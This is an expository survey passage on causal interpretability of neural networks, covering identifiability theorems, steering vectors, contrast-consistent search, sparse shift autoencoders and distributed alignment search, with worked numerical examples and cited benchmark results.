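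Adding noise to P would not fix the problem in the first row either. Let P = A + B + ε and O = P + C + δ, where ε and δ are independent noise, and let the analyst observe an invertible mixture of all five variables. Define Q = P − 2B = A − B + ε. A rival model can replace P with Q and compute O = Q + 2B + C + δ. Under edits to A, B and C, it produces the same pairs as the true model, and it also satisfies the theorem's conditions unless some effects cancel. But it has an extra arrow from B to O, and Q is not a relabelling of P. For edits to A, the published proof excludes such rivals by considering pairs in which A, P and O all stay the same, but no such pairs exist here because every edit changes O.

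This counterexample to the first theorem is a deduction, not a published correction. It requires P to be downstream of the edits and never a target. In the five-variable example, every variable that changes is a target in some of the pairs, so this kind of counterexample does not arise. When a researcher edits only inputs, every internal variable is, like P, downstream of the edits and never a target.

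The pairs can still identify A and B together as a block if the layer preserves them, because edits to C leave both unchanged. P is a function of that block. Edits to A alone and B alone can then separate A from B. This recovers the researcher's own three input numbers from the activations, which helps locate where a layer stores them but doesn't show what the network computes from them.

### What a text edit changes

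If an input consists of three numbers, A, B and C, a researcher can edit A and be sure that B and C stayed the same. With text, it is harder to say what "the same" means. For example, if someone rewrites a job application so that the applicant is a woman, it is unclear whether her education and work history should stay as they were or become those the applicant would have had as a woman.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *LIBERTy* on a causal model whose variables are concepts such as gender and education. GPT-4o turns the values of these concepts into text. To generate a counterfactual, they change one concept, hold the noise fixed, recompute the concepts downstream of it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. In the CV data, for instance, gender affects the applicant's rating only through variables such as education and work experience, so changing gender can change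 those too.

To avoid sampling noise, the team had GPT-4o always pick its most probable next word. Because this alone would have made the texts repetitive, each text also gets a random persona (such as the writer's hobbies and occupation) and a template taken from a real document or an interview format. The counterfactual keeps the same persona and template. The benchmark has 3,247 pairs in three subjects: workplace violence against nurses, disease detection from forum posts, and CV screening.

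The older benchmark, CEBaB, consists of short restaurant reviews that human annotators rewrote to change one concept. Toker and colleagues compare the two benchmarks as tests of explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept affects a model's prediction. One family of methods asks a language model to write the edited text. Another, called matching, looks for the most similar existing text in which the concept has the desired value. Matching worked better than language-model edits on the new benchmark, although an earlier study had found the opposite on CEBaB. The figures below are averages over five models and three data sets. The error measures the distance between the estimated effect and the effect in the structural pairs, and the ordering score is the share of comparisons between two concept changes that a method orders correctly.

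| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Ordering score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general-purpose text encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The written edits did about as well on ordering as random guessing would, even though the prompt told the language model to hold the concept's common causes fixed and let its consequences vary. This prompt worked best of the four that the team tried.

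Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which helps when methods are scored against human edits but not when they are scored against the process that generated the text. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the new texts are also much longer, at over 300 words on average, and depend on at least eight concepts where CEBaB has four. GPT-4o also generates the whole text again, so it may reword passages unrelated to the edited concept. The benchmark counts this rewording as part of the counterfactual because GPT-4o is part of the causal model. Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" rather than gold because the texts are synthetic.

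The benchmark's results suggest that two reasonable ways of changing the same concept can produce pairs different enough to reverse the ranking of methods. The benchmark does not measure how often a human edit changes more than the editor intended.

The human way of editing is well justified for studying a network's internals, although the benchmark does not reward it. The network receives a finished text, in which the words about gender do not cause the words about education. A researcher can therefore change the first and leave the second alone, just as she can with A and B. The structural edit instead tests how the network's output would change if the applicant had lived a different life, and it often changes several parts of the input at once. If gender and education always changed together, the block rule would put them in one block, although a researcher who edits the words directly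 could separate them.

Neither kind of edit lets the editor control exactly which internal features change, since even a one-word change can affect features the editor didn't consider, such as how common the word is.

### Intervening on a whole block

Theorems about paired data often don't determine the coordinates within a block, so one analyst may recover A and B while another recovers A + B and B − A. If the first analyst tests a causal claim by intervening on her block, does the claim still hold in the second analyst's coordinates?

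Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer this for exact abstractions. They treat the coordinates of a learned representation as the variables of a detailed causal model, and the concepts that interest the researcher as the variables of a high-level model. The high-level model is a constructive causal abstraction of the detailed one if two conditions hold:

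- Each high-level variable is a function of its own block of coordinates, and the blocks do not overlap.
- Setting whole blocks to fixed values in the detailed model has the same consequences as setting the corresponding variables in the high-level model.

By the theorem, a one-to-one map T from old states to new ones preserves every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if it changes coordinates separately within each block and then, at most, rearranges the positions of the coordinates. The researcher also has to update the alignment map so that each concept stays assigned to its own block after the rearrangement. Replacing A and B with A + B and B − A changes coordinates only within one block, so the second analyst can make the same causal claims as the first.

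A map that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction. In the simplest case, two binary variables x₁ and x₂ are in separate blocks, and the map replaces x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and keeps y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means setting y₁ to the current value of y₂ instead of to a constant. Recovering x₁ also requires both new coordinates, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. The rival variable Q = P − 2B fails in the same way, because setting P to 8 means setting Q to 8 − 2B, which varies with B.

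Some mixtures don't harm a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues take two blocks of two binary variables, where each concept is the XOR of the variables in its block. XORing x₃ from the second block into both variables of the first mixes the blocks, but the two x₃ terms cancel, so the concepts don't change. The theorem therefore describes what is safe for every abstraction, and a researcher interested in only one may be able to tolerate more mixing.

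Unlike Li and colleagues' results, this theorem assumes deterministic causal models, so the absence of noise inside a network is not a problem. The researcher must already have an exact abstraction to apply it, so it is not a method for finding the blocks or choosing the concept. The pairs may yield a block that contains A and B, but treating that block as P is a further hypothesis, which the theorem assumes.

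If the concept is P and the block holds A and B, several pairs of values for A and B also set P to 8. The high-level model does not distinguish them, so the researcher needs another rule to choose one. Zaghw and colleagues choose the block value closest to the current one, which changes A = 4 and B = 2 to A = 5 and B = 3.

They also tested whether interventions transfer between separately trained models. They generated the data from two pairs of random numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂), and used s₁ and s₂ as the concepts. Each model was an autoencoder with two blocks of two coordinates and a decoder that handles the blocks separately and adds the results. They trained one reference model and ten others, then kept those with a normalised reconstruction error of at most 0.01, which were the reference model and four of the ten.

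Each edit changed a block in the reference model so that its concept took a new value, translated the edited block into another model's coordinates, and decoded it there. The output was compared with the exact observation that results from changing only that concept. The error was about 0.007 in the reference model, roughly the same as that model's error when reconstructing its input. It was between 0.009 and 0.012 in the four other models, so translation added little error.

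Several conditions made the test easier. The decoder had the same additive form as the process that generated the data. The team used observations labelled with s₁ and s₂ to match blocks to concepts, and ran the same observations through both models to fit the translation. They excluded six of the ten models because these reconstructed the data too poorly. Zaghw and colleagues call the experiment an approximate illustration. They leave to future work tests on real neural representations, where nobody can generate the exact answer for comparison.

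## Recovering concepts from paired language-model activations

Zaghw and colleagues start from concepts that a researcher has already chosen and matched to blocks. Other methods look for the concepts themselves in a language model's activations on pairs of texts, without patching anything. Most of them assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept, such as a text's language or its politeness, adds its own direction to the activations in proportion to its strength. In symbols, z = Ac, where z is a layer's activations, c lists the strengths of the concepts, and the columns of the matrix A are the concepts' directions. For two texts with activations z and z̃,

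z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c).

A concept that is equally strong in both texts cancels, so the difference contains only what changed.

### Steering vectors from contrast pairs

The simplest method averages the differences between paired activations. A researcher writes pairs of texts that contrast in one trait, such as formality, subtracts the informal text's activations from the formal text's, and takes the mean over all pairs. Adding the resulting steering vector to the model's activations while it writes should make the text more formal.

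The mean also contains every other concept that differs systematically between the two sides. Suppose a layer has one coordinate each for formality, length and cheerfulness, and four pairs give these differences:

(2, 1, 3), (2, 1, −3), (2, 0, 1), (2, 0, −1).

Their mean is (2, 0.5, 0). Cheerfulness cancels because it rises as much as it falls. Length remains because the formal text is longer in half the pairs and never shorter, so steering with this vector also lengthens the text. In general, the mean difference is A times the average change in the concepts, and a concept drops out only if its average change is zero. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. The four pairs contain enough information to separate formality from length, since formality changes without length in the last two, but averaging discards that information.

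Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that the effect of steering varies from input to input and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Braun found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the steering direction separates the two groups of texts well. He also found that seven ways of wording the prompts gave vectors with clearly different directions but similar performance, and that a behaviour that was easy to steer with one wording tended to be easy with the others. He explains the unreliability by arguing that a single direction is too simple a description of many behaviours.

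Agreement between the differences is a useful measure of their consistency, but it doesn't show whether they isolate a single concept. If every pair differed by (2, 1, 0), the agreement would be perfect, but the mean difference would still mix formality with length. If half the pairs differed by (2, 1, 3) and half by (2, 1, −3), the mean would be the same, but its cosine similarity with each difference would fall to about 0.6.

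### Contrast-consistent search

An earlier method used pairs to look for something harder to label than formality. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out from a model's activations whether a statement is true, without using any true-or-false labels. Contrast-consistent search takes a yes-no question and makes two texts from it, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It first subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the answer word alone is no help. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier p with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

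[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the probe that always returns 0.5. Across six models and ten question-answering data sets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

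Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, satisfy this consistency requirement. For any yes-or-no property f of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can return 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text when f holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero. A probe for truth is the case where f is "the correct answer is yes". For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, and all of them have zero loss.

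A linear probe can't represent every such property, because the layer has to encode the combination of f and the answer word along some direction. This restriction may be weak in practice, because a linear probe can fit any assignment on the training questions if the layer has more dimensions than there are texts and the texts' activation vectors are linearly independent. The data and the training procedure, rather than the objective, then determine which property the probe learns. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, unsupervised methods returned classifiers for the most prominent feature, which was not always knowledge. They expect related problems to persist, such as distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

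Later papers have tried to understand or repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) examines how much the pair differences vary along a feature's direction. If X and Y are the positions of the two texts along that direction, each with mean zero, the variance of X − Y is E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY). A property of the question alone has X = Y, so it contributes nothing to this variance. It can still mislead the probe by giving rise to another feature that differs between the two texts, such as the combination of the property with the answer word. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reformulate the search to make the two-term objective easier to understand. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, adapt the method to check whether a model's representations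 of harmful and safe statements stay consistent when the statements are inverted. These methods still need something that picks out truth, and *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* lists prominent features other than truth among the remaining obstacles.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Contrast-consistent search looks for one feature that flips in every pair. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) use pairs that differ in several concepts, and the set of concepts that change varies from pair to pair. Like Locatello and colleagues, they don't need to know which concepts changed. Their method doesn't require the concepts to be independent, because it assumes that the activations are linear in the concepts.

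The method works on the differences d = z̃ − z. An encoder r turns each difference into a short list of estimated concept changes, and a decoder q turns the list back into a difference. Both are linear maps plus a constant. Training minimises

E‖d − q(r(d))‖²  subject to  E‖r(d)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The constraint makes the model explain each difference with few changes. Since one can't train a network by gradient descent on a count, the experiments limit the sum of absolute values instead.

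The theory concerns the varying concepts, meaning those that change in at least some pairs, and makes four assumptions:

1. The activations are linear in the concepts.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the layer has dimensions. The layer may hold many more concepts in superposition, as long as the others never change within a pair.
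3. The changes that occur in the data span all the varying concepts.
4. The changes are diverse. For every varying concept, the pairs that leave it alone must between them change all the others. Given which concepts change, the sizes of the changes must also have a continuous density.

The first three assumptions give linear identifiability without any constraint on sparsity. Let A_V be the matrix of the directions of the varying concepts, and let Q and R be the decoder and encoder matrices. Perfect reconstruction means that QRA_V and A_V agree on every change in the data, and since these changes span the whole space, QRA_V = A_V. The directions are independent, so the square matrix RA_V is invertible, and Q = A_V L, where L is the inverse of RA_V. The decoder's columns therefore span the right space, but each column may mix all the varying concepts. For example, an encoder that returns A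 + B and B − A allows reconstruction as good as one that returns A and B.

The second proposition adds the fourth assumption and sets β to the average number of concepts that really change in a pair. The decoder's columns are then the true directions, up to order and scale, so each column is a steering vector for a single concept. As *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) observes of such results in general, a smaller class of permitted transformations usually needs stronger assumptions. The proof, which adapts an earlier argument, goes as follows:

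1. Each recovered coordinate is a weighted sum of some of the true changes. Because the changes have a continuous density, the sum is zero with probability zero unless all of its terms are zero. The coordinate is therefore active whenever any concept in its sum changes.
2. Since L is invertible, one can match every true concept to a different coordinate whose sum contains it. Each coordinate is active at least as often as its matched concept changes.
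3. The limit β allows no more activity than that. So a coordinate must be inactive whenever its matched concept stays the same.
4. The pairs that leave this concept alone change all the others, by the diversity condition. If the sum contained any of the others, the coordinate would be active in some of those pairs. It therefore contains only the matched concept.

With three concepts, the diversity condition holds if some pairs change concepts {1, 2}, others {2, 3} and others {1, 3}, because the pairs that leave any one concept unchanged then change both of the others. It fails if some pairs change {1, 2} and the rest change only {3}, because concept 2 never changes while concept 1 stays the same. The pairs then cannot rule out an encoder that replaces concepts 1 and 2 with their sum and difference.

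| Concepts that change | Active coordinates, true concepts | Active coordinates, rival |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 3 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 |

With equal numbers of the first three kinds of pair, the rival encoder needs 2.67 active coordinates on average and the true concepts need 2, so the constraint excludes the rival. With only {1, 2} and {3}, the two encoders need the same number on average, whatever the proportions. The method depends on concepts not always changing together. Despite its name, it doesn't require that few concepts change in each pair, since two out of three change every time in the first example.

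#### Results on two language models

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the last token's activations at the final layer of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They built four data sets of roughly 100 to 200 word pairs each, such as English words with French translations or "king" with "queen". In one data set, gender, language or both may change. In another, the language changes from English to either French or German, which gives two correlated concepts. They also used existing data on truthfulness, sycophancy (flattery of the user), refusal, and biographies labelled by gender and profession. The score is the average correlation between the learned coordinates and the true labels under the best matching, where 1 is perfect. The table compares the method with sparse autoencoders that others had trained on large general data sets, and with linear probes trained on the labels.

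| Data | Gemma: sparse shift | Gemma: sparse autoencoder | Gemma: labelled probe | Pythia: sparse shift | Pythia: sparse autoencoder | Pythia: labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlated languages | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
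| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The large advantage on correlated languages in Gemma is the best evidence for the theory, because a method without guarantees should fail on correlated concepts. In Pythia the advantage shrinks to 0.01, well inside the reported spread of 0.07, although the sparse autoencoders that the team itself trained on the same data did clearly worse there. The rows for language, gender and truthfulness are weak evidence about separating concepts. Only one concept varies in each, so under the linear hypothesis all the differences lie along one line.

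The theorem also requires the encoder to have exactly as many outputs as there are varying concepts. When the researchers gave it more outputs, the score on the small data sets fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but the steering vectors became more accurate. They conclude that the score alone is not enough to compare models. Steering worked in some of their tests. A direction for English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. They also steered Gemma with the column that correlated best with gender labels, and the model switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with a sparse autoencoder's direction.

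#### On-off concepts and random pairs

Concepts such as gender in these word lists don't satisfy the continuity part of the fourth assumption, because the change is always the same size. The data with gender and language contain equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, or both. In all four of the mixed pairs printed as examples, such as "Duc" with "Duchess", the two changes have opposite signs if one counts masculine to feminine and English to French as positive. Suppose this held throughout, and consider a rival encoder that returns gender and the sum of the two changes:

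| Pair changes | True coordinates active | Rival coordinates active |
|---|---|---|
| Gender only | 1 | 2 |
| Language only | 1 | 1 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 2 | 1 |

Both descriptions need 4/3 active coordinates on average, so the objective in the theorem scores them equally. This is a deduction from the printed examples. Real word pairs don't all shift the activations by the same amount, and the experiments use a different penalty, so the trained model may still recover the right description. Mixing the directions of the changes and including fewer pairs that change both concepts would remove the tie.

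Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to obtain because one can draw any two texts at random. Independent pairs carry no more information about hidden variables than single texts do, so identifying the concepts then depends on the linearity and sparsity assumptions. Two random texts can share a concept exactly only if some strength of the concept has positive probability, for example if the concept is often absent. If its strength varies continuously whenever it is present, the changes can still have a density, and the fourth assumption can hold. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because almost every concept differs between some two random texts, so the varying concepts may well outnumber the layer's dimensions. Carefully matched pairs avoid this problem but require the work that random pairs were meant to save.

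#### The pairs decide between A, B and their sum

Suppose a layer linearly stores two numbers, A and B, which we treat as continuous. A researcher who edits A alone in some pairs and B alone in others will recover A and B, for the same reason as in the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues. Another researcher makes some pairs that change A and B by equal amounts, such as (4, 2, 8) and (5, 3, 8), and others that change them by opposite amounts, such as (4, 2, 8) and (5, 1, 8). Each of these pairs changes both A and B, but changes only one of P = A + B and B − A. The sparsest description uses P and B − A, so the method returns those instead of A and B.

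The layer is the same in both cases, and the second proposition applies to both. The theorem treats whichever description makes the pairs sparse and diverse as the true concepts, and that description depends on how the researcher made the pairs. Neither result shows whether the network adds A and B. This is a deduction from the propositions.

### Causal differentiating concepts

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) use the model's behaviour to decide which concepts matter. They sort inputs into behaviour classes, such as high, medium and low probability of refusal, and look for the concepts that would have to change to move an input from one class to another. The method requires these classes but no concept labels or ready-made pairs.

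In their example, a language model is given a short biography and predicts whether the person earns six figures. It predicts yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, it predicts yes more often for men than for women. This gives four behaviour classes determined by two concepts, occupation and gender.

The definition uses interchange interventions, though only in the high-level model. A concept is the causal differentiating concept between classes k and l if two conditions hold:

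- For some input in class k, replacing this concept's value with that of an input in class l moves it to class l.
- Replacing any other single concept never does so.

The method assumes that every concept plays this role for at least one pair of classes, and that the probability of each class is proportional to exp(w · z), where z lists the concepts and w is a set of weights for the class. It then trains a small encoder on the model's final layer with two objectives. First, the encoder's outputs must predict the behaviour class through a predictor of the same exponential form. Second, for every two classes, the method estimates a shift along one coordinate that must move some example in the first class onto some example in the second. Together, the shifts must cover all the coordinates.

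The first objective identifies the concepts up to a linear mixture and an offset. The logarithm of a class probability is linear in both the true concepts and the learned ones, so given enough classes with sufficiently varied weights, each set is a linear function of the other. The second objective removes the mixture, because a shift in one true concept must appear as a shift in one learned coordinate. This argument is close to that of Ahuja and colleagues.

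The two assumptions conflict in the income example if the concepts are continuous. Let w_H, w_M and w_F be the class weights for high earners, middle-earning men and middle-earning women. For occupation alone to separate high earners from the other two classes, w_H − w_M and w_H − w_F must be nonzero only for occupation. Subtracting one from the other shows that w_M − w_F can also be nonzero only for occupation, although gender is what separates the men from the women. The conflict matters less with a few discrete occupation levels, because the boundaries between classes can then slant without misclassifying anyone. This is also a deduction from the definitions.

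The synthetic experiments use this layout with normally distributed concepts, so they violate the first assumption to some degree, but the method still works. The table gives the same kind of matched correlation score as before for the full method and two baselines without the shift objective.

| Data | Reconstruction only | With class prediction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 concepts, linear mixing | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
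| Synthetic, 2 concepts, dense nonlinear mixing | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, 3 concepts, dense nonlinear mixing | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Biographies, DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Biographies, Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

For Llama, the two most useful features of ready-made sparse autoencoders scored 0.51. Even when Goyal and colleagues used the labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders scored lower on a separate measure of disentanglement, at 0.76 against 0.86. As they acknowledge, the comparison is uneven because the autoencoders were not trained to predict these classes.

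In the biography test, the researchers simulated the income judgements from the gender and occupation labels, so the language models never made them. The result shows that the activations encode these concepts in a form the method can separate, but it doesn't show that the models use them to make decisions.

The case study on refusal does use a model's own behaviour. Goyal and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only look harmful, grouped them by the probability of a refusal, and trained an encoder with two outputs. When the encoder was trained only to predict the class, the three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters that differed in both coordinates. With the shift objective, the clusters lined up with the axes, and the researchers interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. The plots for Qwen-7B were similar. But the shift objective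 rewards differences along a single coordinate, so the alignment is partly a product of training. There is no ground truth for the two concepts, and the researchers named them by looking at the plot. A more direct test would be to change one coordinate inside the model and see whether refusals change as predicted.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering intervenes on the model, but we can't tell from a successful intervention which direction was responsible. Suppose the later layers respond only to h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0) to the activations (h₁, h₂) has the same effect as adding (0, 1), since both raise the sum by 1. The two vectors differ by (−1, 1), which the later layers ignore.

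Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalise this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small steering vector v with strength α changes the output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this approximate effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors fit the same outputs. They say that J commonly has such directions in large models.

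However, J depends on the prompt, and their definition requires equivalent vectors to behave alike on every prompt. Because the proof uses a single J, it establishes the stronger claim only if some direction has no effect on any prompt. Observing all the scores would still determine Jv, and therefore the part of v that the later layers respond to on that prompt. Both qualifications are deductions from the definitions.

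Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 50 contrast pairs for each of five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random unit vector perpendicular to v and used classifiers to rate the trait in the steered texts. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference in average ratings divided by the ratings' standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A harder test with 50 random directions per trait gave averages between 0.08 and 0.29, and three of the ten averages were above 0.2.

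A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to matter much for any one trait, so these small effects would also be expected if a single direction controlled the trait and v contained it. A more informative test compared v with the direction in which the activations vary most, which was found by a different method. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.26. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and d was 0.19. Such small differences would be expected if many vectors were equivalent, but also if neither vector changed the ratings much. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing each steered model with the unsteered one.

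Pairs can also identify a direction that has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer holds P, B − A and C, and the later layers compute O = P + C. Pairs that change one of the three at a time identify the direction for B − A just as well as the direction for P. But steering along B − A by any amount leaves the output for (4, 2, 8) at 14.

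## What the output of the patched run adds, and what it leaves open

An interchange intervention produces an output that the researcher can compare with a prediction, which the pairs in the theorems lack. This comparison rules out some directions that pairs alone cannot. For example, swapping P between the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (2, 6, 7) should give 16, but if she swaps the direction for B − A, the network still outputs 14. She can also use the comparison to search for the site.

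### Distributed alignment search

A network need not store P in a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons,

h₁ = 0.6P − 0.8C,  h₂ = 0.8P + 0.6C,

and the later layers compute 1.4h₂ − 0.2h₁, which equals P + C. The activations are (−2.8, 9.6) on the base and (−0.8, 10.6) on the source. Swapping the first neuron gives an output of 13.6, swapping the second gives 15.4 and swapping both gives 15, so no choice of neurons produces 16.

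Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, changes the coordinates before the swap:

1. Multiply both activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects them without changing lengths or angles. The right R turns the base into (6, 8) and the source into (8, 7), so that the first coordinate is P and the second is C.
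2. Copy the first k coordinates of the source into the base. With k = 1 this gives (8, 8).
3. Rotate back, which gives the activations (−1.6, 11.2).
4. Run the later layers on these activations. The output is 16.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and use gradient descent to change R so that the predicted output becomes more probable.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Writing ĥ for the patched activations, the search minimises

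−Σ log p(y | b, ĥ), where y = M(b; P ← P(s)).

Two later papers describe more efficient versions of the method. The version in *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the k directions to be swapped instead of the whole matrix. The original method also requires the researcher to try different values of k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

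The label y comes from the hypothesis. On the usual pair, a researcher who thinks the site holds A trains towards 12 instead of 16. This is much stronger supervision than in the theorems, where the analyst has only the observations and isn't told which variable to find. A low loss shows that some direction produces the answers the hypothesis predicts, but not that a search without those labels would have singled out P.

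In interchange intervention training, Geiger and colleagues use the same labels to train the network, keeping the alignment map fixed and adjusting the network's weights until the patched outputs match the predictions. If the loss is zero on every pair, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In their small network for logical AND, one update on a failing swap raised the accuracy from 81.25% to 100%. The weight of 0.45 grew to 0.5012 and the weight of 0.5 to 0.5512, with small changes elsewhere. In tests on images, navigation instructions and sentence pairs, the method did better than multi-task training and data augmentation. Because the method builds an algorithm into the network, its success doesn't show what the network computed before training.

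### Predictions that differ and predictions that coincide

If the site holds a sum of some of the inputs, the predicted output is 14 plus the change in that sum from base to source. The table gives the predictions for the usual source and for a less useful one.

| What the site carries | Source (2, 6, 7) | Source (3, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 16 |
| A | 12 | 13 |
| B | 18 | 17 |
| C | 13 | 13 |
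| B + C | 17 | 16 |
| A and B, stored separately | 16 | 16 |

With the source (3, 5, 7), A and C both fall by 1, and P and B + C both rise by 2, so the test cannot distinguish A from C or P from B + C. When a researcher draws the inputs at random from 1 to 10, A and C change by the same amount in 6.7% of pairs. The other pairs distinguish A from C and P from B + C.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses pairs chosen so that competing hypotheses predict different outputs. It uses a multiple-choice task to test whether a site holds the position of the correct choice or its letter. Suppose the base labels its choices A to D, the source labels its choices W to Z, and the source's correct answer is the second choice. Patching the site should make the network answer B if the site holds the position, and X if it holds the letter. If both questions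 used the letters A to D, both hypotheses would predict B.

However, no choice of source breaks the tie between P and the combination of A and B. P(s) = A(s) + B(s) for every source s, so the two predictions agree on all million pairs.

The tie also affects the search. Suppose a layer stores A and B in two neurons and the network has not added them yet. Distributed alignment search can rotate these activations into (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2 and swap only the first. For the usual pair, this turns (4, 2) into (5, 3), and the output is 16. The search for P therefore succeeds at a layer before the addition. It would succeed even on the input numbers themselves, in a network that adds B and C first, provided the network also correctly adds fractions and numbers slightly out of range. So a perfect score for P does not show that the network ever computes A + B as an intermediate step. This is a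 deduction from the method's definition.

A natural next test is to swap A alone. *Finding Alignments* includes a check of this kind. In a task about whether two objects are equal, the search found a perfect alignment for the equality relation, and the researchers could not decompose it into representations of the individual objects. In a task about whether one word entails another, the alignment was also perfect, but they could decompose it into representations of the words. The second network therefore still represented the individual words at that site, which testing the high-level variable alone would not have revealed.

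### What pairs that agree on P could add

Pairs that agree on P isolate it only for someone who has already decided to look for it. With these pairs, the output cannot show whether the layer stores P or stores A and B separately, because swapping P between (4, 2, 8) and (3, 3, 8) leaves the output at 14, and so does swapping A and B together. Comparing the activations can help, since if they match on every pair that agrees on both P and C, that rules out the layer storing A and B separately.

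A mismatch is harder to interpret because it does not refute the claim that the network uses only P. Suppose the layer has two neurons, h₁ = P and h₂ = 0.1(B − A), while C bypasses the layer and the later layers ignore h₂. The activations are (6, −0.2) for (4, 2, 8) and (6, 0) for (3, 3, 8), but the difference does not affect the output. Grant and colleagues note that distributed alignment search sets aside a subspace for such irrelevant activity.

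Whether the search for A succeeds can also depend on the scale of h₂, a neuron that the network does not use. If h₂ is B − A, the direction (h₁ − h₂)/√2 equals √2·A. Swapping it lowers h₁ by 2 and gives 12, as the hypothesis predicts for A. If h₂ is 0.1(B − A), no single direction passes this test on all pairs, because an orthogonal map cannot rescale h₂. The network computes its output in the same way in both cases, because the later layers use only h₁.

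To see this, let u = (cos θ, sin θ) be the direction and ε the scale of B − A. The swap must change the output by the change in A, which is half the change in P minus half the change in B − A. Matching the coefficients of these two changes gives cos²θ = ½ and ε sin θ cos θ = −½. These equations have a solution only if ε is 1 or −1.

### Alignment maps without limits

An orthogonal matrix is only one possible alignment map. The definition of a distributed interchange intervention by Geiger and colleagues allows any bijective map, meaning any one-to-one translation of the activations that one can undo. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if researchers use that freedom. They prove that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

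- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some choice of activations produces any given output.
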